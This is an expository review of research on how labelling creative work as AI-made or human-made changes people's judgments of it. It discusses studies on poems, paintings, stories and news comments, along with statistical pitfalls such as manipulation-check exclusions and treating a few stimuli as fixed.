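Bianchi and colleagues describe another approach, in which people watched robots draw portraits and could have their own drawn. These people rated the drawings higher than both people who were only told that a robot had made them and people who were told nothing. Watching shows the robot's effort, but sitting for a portrait is also fun, which could have raised the ratings. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Struggle Premium* that evidence of the creative process, such as videos, improved students' opinions of AI-made works, but with only 70 students, their survey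 is weak evidence.

### A mind behind the work

Many people think that art conveys something its maker felt. On that view, an AI's poem about grief is empty however good its lines are, because no one was grieving. If this is why an AI label lowers people's judgments, the penalty should be larger for emotional or personal work, and smaller among people who think an AI has an emotional life.

People seem to treat being moved as a sign of a human author. *Beauty Is Human* analyzed an online test of 50 pictures. When people's explanations mentioned qualities such as beauty, soul or emotion, they guessed "human" 80% of the time, compared with 50% across all explanations. But Bianchi and colleagues give examples of people enjoying things without caring what the maker felt. Fans go to concerts by the virtual pop star Hatsune Miku knowing that she isn't real, and hardly anyone asks what the designer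 of a nice pair of shoes was feeling.

Raj and colleagues' experiments give the explanation little support. First-person stories and human characters didn't reliably increase the penalty. Reading an article on AI's emotional abilities didn't shrink it, even though a check before Study 3a had shown that the article raised people's opinion of those abilities. This is evidence against the idea that readers rate AI writing lower because they think AI is bad at emotion. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they want an author who has feelings, since someone can believe that an AI writes skilfully about grief without believing that it feels grief.

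Zhang and colleagues asked half of 85 students to attend to the story and emotions in paintings and the other half to attend to technique. The instructions did not detectably change what the students attended to. Students reported paying more attention to emotion in paintings labeled as human-made, and the researchers used this in a mediation analysis. Because the attempt to change attention had failed, that analysis has the same weakness as the others.

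### Attitudes to AI

A person who thinks AI companies steal from artists may rate an AI's painting low without considering the effort behind it. If the penalty comes from such attitudes, it should be largest among people who dislike AI and small or absent among people who like it. Todasco and Cesare found this pattern in people's willingness to recommend a story. Zhang and colleagues found it for paintings, where 60 students with more positive attitudes to AI showed a smaller gap between the two labels on all four ratings. Neither study assigned attitudes at random, so the pattern may be due to something else associated with them, such as experience with good AI work.

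Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how people felt. They had 120 students choose between pairs of paintings, one supposedly by a company's artists and the other by an AI that the company might buy. Half the students read that the AI would lighten the artists' workload, and the other half read that it might replace some of the artists. Students who read about replacement chose the AI's paintings less often on every question, by about 0.5 to 1.25 standard deviations. Both groups chose the paintings labeled as human more often.

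The replacement story made students feel more threatened, but it also meant their votes could affect artists' jobs. They read that the company would consider cutting artists if the AI did well, so they may have voted against the AI's painting out of decency, even if they thought it was just as good. This might also explain why feeling threatened did not account for the penalty in either of the two experiments where Raj and colleagues measured it, since their studies put no jobs at stake.

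### Is a label effect a bias?

A label can reasonably change how readers judge the same content. Readers in these experiments see one version with one label, and they don't know that others see it with a different label. If they are unsure how good it is, the source is evidence. An editor who has received hundreds of dull AI-written submissions has a reason to expect the next one to be dull.

Here is an invented example. A judge's rating is 0.7 times their own impression of an idea plus 0.3 times what they expect from its source. They expect 5.0 from people and 4.2 from AI. If the idea strikes them as a 5.5, they will rate it

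0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 5.0 = 5.35 with a human label

0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 5.11 with an AI label

The gap is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, whatever their impression was. No dislike of AI is involved.

The best weights can be calculated. Suppose that ideas from a given source vary around its average with a standard deviation of τ, and that a judge's impression typically misses the true quality by σ. If both follow a bell curve, the most accurate rating puts a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²) on the impression. With τ = 1, a σ of 0.65 gives a weight of about 0.7. A more confident judge, with a σ of 0.33, should put a weight of 0.9 on their impression, which shrinks the gap to 0.08. A judge with a σ of 1 should weigh their impression and the source's average equally, which widens the gap to 0.40.

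Labels should therefore have less effect on people who are confident in their judgment, and on anyone judging something whose quality is easy to see. This fits Kruger and colleagues' finding that effort matters most when quality is hard to judge. Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Raters who were confident in their own writing marked down AI-drafted stories at least as much as other raters did. This is only a rough test, because confidence in one's writing is different from confidence in one's judgment of a particular story.

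Raj and colleagues' articles about AI did not shrink the penalty, which is harder to reconcile with this account. If readers mark AI writing down because they expect less of it, raising their expectations should reduce the penalty. In the invented example, expecting 4.6 from AI instead of 4.2 would halve the gap.

Relying on the source is a mistake when people's expectations about it are wrong. In Porter and Machery's experiment, people who were told nothing about who wrote the poems gave the AI's poems 5.30 on average and the human ones 4.18. Other participants rated the same poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets had written them than when told that an AI program had. Anyone who expected the AI's poems to be worse was wrong about these ten poems, at least by the standards of similar readers. To detect such an error, researchers need to know what people expect from each source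 and how its work scores without labels, as well as the size of the label effect.

Another reply to the charge of bias doesn't depend on anyone's forecast being right. People may value things because other people made them. A father who prefers his daughter's drawing to a better one by a stranger has not misjudged either drawing. Similarly, a reader may want a poem to come from a person, and learning that it didn't takes away something they cared about, even if the words are just as good.

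Something similar seems to happen with sympathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people preferred to hear from a human even though they rated the AI's replies as better. They also thought the AI's replies had taken more effort, so neither lower quality nor lower effort can explain the overall preference. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports a similar reaction among creators. Using AI lowered their sense of authenticity and love in what they had made, and they didn't have to guess its quality from a label.

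A preference for human authors is a good reason to choose one text over another, but it is a bias when judging how well a text is written. Raj and colleagues' readers marked AI writing down even when asked to judge its objective quality. Some may have let that preference affect their ratings, while others may have been making an honest guess about quality, and we can't tell which readers did which from the ratings alone.

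## Why is the effect of a label on creative work hard to isolate?

A label's effect is hard to isolate even when groups of readers see the same poem and only the label differs. Readers without a label guess the author, some readers with a label never notice it, and those who do notice it interpret it in different ways. The label's effect may also vary from poem to poem.

### Readers guess when there is no label

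*Beauty Is Human* shows how closely people's guesses about authorship are related to their enjoyment. In autumn 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten ran an online test that asked people whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Human artists had made 24 of them, including Renaissance paintings and recent digital art, and AI image generators had made the other 26. The blog's author had left out AI pictures with obvious defects such as malformed hands. The median score among the 11,123 participants was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

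After judging the pictures, 9,152 of these people named a favourite that they had judged. They had called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Some of this gap could come from people who call most pictures human. The study therefore fitted a model with a separate term for each person and each picture:

judged human = β × favourite + person + picture + error

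The person term accounts for how often someone says "human" in general, and the picture term for how human the picture looks to everyone. The remaining gap, β, was 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so it can't come from people recognising famous paintings.

People with a low opinion of AI art often still liked it. Among those with the lowest opinion, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of these people believed a human had made it. Among those with the highest opinion, 60% chose an AI-made favourite, and 56% of these people believed a human had made it.

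The study found the same pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment. Participants who had to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each poem rated the poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher on the seven-point scale than those they thought were AI-written, after adjusting for differences between the poems. Telling other participants that poets rather than an AI program had written the poems raised ratings by a similar amount, 0.81 points.

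When readers both rate a poem and guess who wrote it, a link between the two answers doesn't show that the guess affected the rating. Suspecting an AI might make people enjoy a poem less, as a label could, but people who find a poem moving may also reason that only a person could have written it. Sensing an intention behind the poem might both raise a reader's rating and make them more likely to guess that a person wrote it. Readers might also want their two answers to agree.

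Porter and Machery's participants rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, but that doesn't settle whether suspicion lowered the ratings or dislike led to suspicion, because the consent page said the study was about authorship and may have made them suspicious from the start. The picture test offers some support for both directions. The gap was larger among people who disliked AI art most (24.8 points) than among those who liked it most (16.6), as one would expect if suspicion spoils enjoyment. But people who like AI art have little reason to let suspicion spoil a picture, and their gap was still two thirds as large.

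The effect of disclosure depends on whether suspecting AI lowers a rating or disliking a work raises the suspicion. If suspicion lowers a rating as much as an AI label does, disclosure affects only people who had assumed a human author. In the picture test, 84% of people thought the AI-made *Paris Scene* was human work, and 9% thought so of the AI-made *Ancient Gate*. If the label has the same effect on those people for both pictures, disclosure would lower the average rating of *Paris Scene* about nine times as much. But if liking shapes the guess and the guess doesn't affect liking, people who see no label haven't yet lowered their ratings because of AI, so disclosure could lower both pictures' ratings equally.

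### When a missing label works like an AI label

In *Label Over Logic*, 505 people used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the reasoning in 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. All the comments came from a dataset that people had written with AI assistance, but the researchers told different groups different things about the comments' source. The table shows the average ratings.

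| Stated source | Sound comments | Fallacious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 |
| No source given | 3.87 | 2.40 |

The AI label lowered ratings of the fallacious comments by 0.82 points compared with the human label. It raised them by 0.13 compared with no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A researcher who made only the second comparison would have concluded that the AI label has no effect.

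People may treat a missing source as a warning. When asked to rank the five options, 461 of the 505 participants put "no source disclosure" last, and some described undisclosed sources as suspicious. But they ranked the options at the end, after answering a question that listed every possible source, so the ranking may reflect a preference they had not considered while reading. The human label may also have made people less careful. Groups whose label put a human first finished the study about three minutes sooner, on average, than the others.

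In Todasco and Cesare's study, unlabelled stories also scored lowest, though the difference was not reliable. In Porter and Machery's data, by contrast, readers judged 61% of the AI's poems to be human-written. Readers can make different assumptions about who wrote an unlabelled news comment and an unlabelled poem, so "no label" can be a different condition in different experiments.

### Readers who miss the label

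Of the 43 people who couldn't correctly say who had supposedly written Todasco and Cesare's story, 42 correctly answered a question about its plot, so they had read the story but not taken in the author line above it. In Rae's *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people each read three short texts, such as news articles or jokes, one labelled with a person's name, one with a person's name "with AI assistance" and one as "AI-generated". When asked afterwards what had differed between the texts, only 33.2% picked the creator.

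Researchers often exclude people who fail such a check, because a label can hardly affect someone who never saw it. The trouble is that the label itself can influence who fails. Suppose, to invent an example, that a label has no effect on anyone's rating. Each group has 70 careful readers, who give the story a 5, and 30 careless ones, who give it a 4. All the careful readers remember the author. An AI author is surprising, so 15 of the careless readers remember that too, but none of them remember an ordinary human byline. After the exclusions, the averages are

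human label: 5.00

AI label: (70 × 5 + 15 × 4) / 85 = 4.82

The exclusions alone have created a 0.18-point penalty, about as large as the 0.20-point difference that Todasco and Cesare measured. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, warn that such exclusions can seriously bias results.

It is not known whether this happened in Todasco and Cesare's study. Among readers who saw *Firefly Summer* under the human byline, 27% failed the check, compared with 12% of the other readers. That was the most extreme of six groups, so the *p*-value of 0.012 overstates the evidence for a real imbalance. Even if the imbalance is due to chance, it still distorts the comparison unless the forgetful readers would have rated the stories like everyone else.

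Readers can also fail a check because they don't believe the label. A reader who thinks a story sounds like a chatbot's may answer "AI" despite having seen a human name. Excluding such readers leaves mostly people who found the name convincing in the human-label group, which probably inflates the label effect. This may be why the label effect in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment on political messages grew when the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label.

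The alternative is to analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. This keeps the groups comparable, but it measures the effect of showing a label rather than of knowing who made the work. That is the right quantity for a platform deciding whether to add labels, because its users will overlook some of them too. A psychologist studying how people react to AI authorship would get an underestimate, because the analysis includes participants who missed the label.

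Dividing a label's measured effect by the share of people who noticed it gives the effect on those people only if the label affected nobody else. In Rae's experiment, satisfaction was 0.09 points lower for texts labelled as AI-generated than for those with a human name. If a third of readers noticed the labels and nobody else was affected, the drop among those who noticed would be about 0.27 points. But a label can influence people who don't later recall it, and some of Rae's readers may have seen the labels without thinking of them as the main difference. Simulations in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) show that a standard correction that assumes no effect on people who didn't notice can be badly wrong even when the check is almost perfect.

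Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping everyone and calculating a range for the effect on people who would pass the check under any label. In the simplest version, we assume that everyone who remembers the human byline would also have remembered the AI label. In the invented example, the AI group then has 15 extra people who passed. Removing the group's 15 lowest ratings gives an effect of 0, and removing the 15 highest gives −0.21. The range contains the true effect, but we can learn little about its size from the data when 22% of the readers have failed the check.

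### What readers infer from a label

Readers who notice a label infer more from it than whether a human or an AI made the work. The name "Claude" brings to mind a company and a product. "AI-generated" suggests a few minutes of work, and perhaps a publisher who wanted to save money. Human labels vary just as much, from "a participant in a prior study" in most of Raj and colleagues' experiments to the names of well-known poets in Porter and Machery's work.

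A label effect is the difference between reactions to a text labeled as AI-written and one labeled as human-written, so a more impressive human author makes it larger. This may partly explain why the effect was 0.81 points in Porter and Machery's experiment but averaged only about a third of a point in Raj and colleagues' experiments. The texts also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the poets' names contributed. Haverals and Martin found that other wordings shrank the label effect among AI models by about a third, which suggests that the names could matter a good deal.

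Labels that mention both a person and an AI are even less clear. Rae asked 1,641 participants what "By John Doe with AI assistance" meant. Of these, 144 thought the person supplied the concept and the AI wrote the text, 111 thought the AI corrected the person's draft, and 115 thought the AI did everything. Others thought one had supplied the facts and the other had done the writing. In *Label Over Logic*, people took "human with AI assistance" to mean a human's ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas checked by a human. Their ratings of fallacious comments differed by 0.78 points between these two labels, almost as much as between "human" and "AI".

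A label's wording and the reason given for using AI also affect how people respond. People tend to see the terms "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" as signs of an intent to mislead, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to cut costs.

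Researchers can't fully remove these associations, because some are part of what it means for an AI to have made something. Anyone who learns that a chatbot wrote a story also learns that it probably took seconds. Researchers can add that the AI worked for a long time, but that description has associations of its own, as with the fictional SuperPainter and its 500 million yuan budget. Experiments can therefore measure the effect of a particular description, and researchers can vary the description to see how much the result depends on it.

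### Labels affect the works without them

People who see labels on some items draw conclusions about the unlabelled ones. Mitrevska and colleagues note that unlabelled news gains credibility when other items carry warnings, and that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. *Unspectacular Feed* reports a similar result for images. AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The labels also made people doubt true claims with labelled images.

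This is a problem for experiments that show each person both labelled and unlabelled works. As with Kickstarter's rule, the gap between the two includes whatever the unlabelled works gain, so it overstates how much the label harms the labelled works. Showing each person a single work avoids the problem, but it also leaves out that gain, which occurs on any real website where only some items have labels.

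### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may guess what a study is testing and change their answers as a result, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who sees "written by AI" above a poem and is then asked how creative it is can easily guess the hypothesis, and might lower their rating to be helpful or raise it to seem fair-minded. As Mitrevska and colleagues point out, ratings collected after people have seen a work can't show whether a label changed what they perceived or what they were willing to say. This is one reason researchers record brain activity, though the recordings don't show whether someone likes a picture.

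Researchers also have to decide when to ask people about their attitudes to AI. If they ask before showing the story, they remind people of their opinions just before the label appears, which could strengthen its effect. If they ask afterwards, the label may already have changed the answers, so the people who say they like AI under one label may not be comparable to those who say so under another. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off, along with a third design that randomly assigns participants to answer before or after, and calculates how far off each design's results could be. Findings about which readers penalise AI most, including those of Todasco and Cesare, depend on this choice.

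Ratings have no consequences for the people who give them, so they are easy to adjust. Choices are harder to fake, and labels often affect them less. Readers in Rae's study were less satisfied with texts labelled as AI-generated and thought their creators less qualified, but the label had no detectable effect on ratings of originality or trustworthiness, or on which text readers chose. Fewer than 5% mentioned the creator when explaining their choice. Most said they had relied on personal interest or the amount of detail. One reader, for example, picked an article on anxiety because she suffers from it.

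This result is weaker evidence about informed choices than it looks, because two thirds of Rae's readers did not report noticing the labels. The choices were also hypothetical. But the result fits Abel's experiment, in which readers rated a story lower when it had an AI label but were willing to pay just as much to finish it. Researchers who measure only ratings may overestimate how much a label changes what people do.

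### Two stories and five objects

Todasco and Cesare used two stories, and Ashkinaze and colleagues used five objects. The two stories are a sample of the stories the researchers could have chosen, just as the 254 readers are a sample of all readers. The AI label lowered the average index by 0.42 points for *Firefly Summer* and by 0.03 for *The Endless Summer*. There were too few readers to tell whether the label affected the two stories differently, and two stories are too few to predict its effect on a third.

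Adding readers doesn't solve this. Suppose the true label effect varies from text to text with a standard deviation of τ, individual ratings vary by σ, and researchers use *m* texts and *n* people per label, each of whom reads one text. The variance of the estimated average effect is then

τ²/*m* + 2σ²/*n*

Adding people shrinks the second term, but only adding texts shrinks the first, which comes from differences between texts. A standard analysis that ignores these differences leaves out the first term. With enough people, it will detect the label's effect on these particular texts and wrongly treat it as an effect on texts in general.

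The table shows how often a test would give a significant result in an invented case where the label has no effect on average. The label's effect varies across texts with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A sound test would give a significant result 5% of the time.

| People per label | False positives with 2 texts | False positives with 50 texts |
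|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 26% |

*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) cites work by Judd and others showing that the rate can approach 100%. The remedy is to treat texts, like people, as a random sample in the analysis and to let the label's effect vary from text to text, which restores the missing term. *Label Over Logic* applies only part of this remedy. Its main analysis allows some comments to score higher than others, but it assumes that a label changes the ratings of all fallacious comments by the same amount. The full remedy also requires many texts, because two give almost no information about τ.

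In the picture test, the 95% confidence interval for the 22.1-point gap runs from 21.3 to 22.9 if the pictures are treated as fixed. Even with 50 pictures, allowing for variation between them makes the interval about three times as wide, from 19.6 to 24.6. Estimates for single pictures ranged from 5.3 to 38.1 points, so a researcher with 9,000 participants and two pictures could have reported almost any gap in that range with a narrow confidence interval.

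Raj and colleagues' evidence is more convincing than the size of any one experiment suggests, because the penalty appeared with many different texts. But most of those texts came from ChatGPT, and all were short.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that studies of labels may have mixed results partly because they use volunteers from online panels, who may respond differently from one panel to the next. Its own experiment used a random sample of British adults. They thought an article was less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had little other effect.

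### People who write the prompt know the source

These difficulties arise even with readers, who can be kept from knowing who wrote a story. Someone who types a request into a chatbot knows the reply came from an AI, so researchers who want to separate the effect of the AI's ideas from the effect of knowing their source have to change how the person and the AI work together.

One way to isolate the label's effect is to misdescribe the partner. Hwang and Won did this by telling some people that a research assistant was a chatbot and others that a chatbot was a research assistant. This works only while participants believe the description, and people can recognize modern chatbots by their speed and style. Hwang and Won excluded people who didn't believe it, which brings back the problem of excluding participants after assignment.

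Deceiving participants also raises ethical concerns. *Label Over Logic* required approval from a review board and a debriefing in which participants learned that the stated sources were false. People who have learned this may be less likely to believe the labels in the next study, and many of these studies recruit from the same website.

Even if the deception is perfect, a label can change the content of a live conversation, because what people write depends on who they think is reading, and the partner's replies depend on what they write. Someone who thinks they are talking to a machine may send short commands and get generic ideas back, while someone who expects a human may explain the problem and get better ones. Wieland and colleagues prevented this with a script that sent everyone the same ideas, whatever they wrote. That makes the comparison cleaner, but the script is a poor substitute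 for ChatGPT because it doesn't respond to what people write.

Researchers can avoid lying about sources by telling everyone that some suggestions come from people and some from an AI, without saying which. Comparing the suggestions then shows the effect of their content, to the extent that people can't guess the source, but not the effect of knowing the source, because nobody is told it. The announcement also influences people. Ashkinaze and colleagues' advance notice may have made participants suspicious of unlabelled ideas, and both Peng and colleagues and Zhang and Gosline found slightly lower ratings among people who knew only that an AI might be involved. In a live chat, this design would also need human partners who can write as quickly as a model.

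For these reasons, researchers usually replace the conversation with a fixed list of suggestions. This keeps the content constant, but it removes the requests, follow-up questions and revisions that make up most of what people do with a chatbot. The results apply best to ideas people come across and may not carry over to ideas they ask for.

### Which rating is the accurate one?

In Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues' *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), raters could not tell AI-written texts from human ones in a blind test. But they preferred texts labelled "Human Generated" over those labelled "AI Generated" by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this bias leads people to undervalue AI's performance.

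The experiment shows that labels change ratings, but judging which ratings are more accurate requires knowing how good the texts are. A gap between two ratings of the same text could mean that the AI label makes people too harsh, that the human label makes them too generous, or both. *Label Over Logic* allows a firmer conclusion because its researchers knew which comments contained a fallacy. Readers who saw the human label rated the faulty comments higher than those who saw the AI label, so in that study the human label misled people, and readers who saw the AI label judged those comments better.

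Stories and poems have no answer key. Averaging the ratings of many readers who saw no label doesn't provide one, because the average reflects what those readers liked while they made their own guesses about the author.
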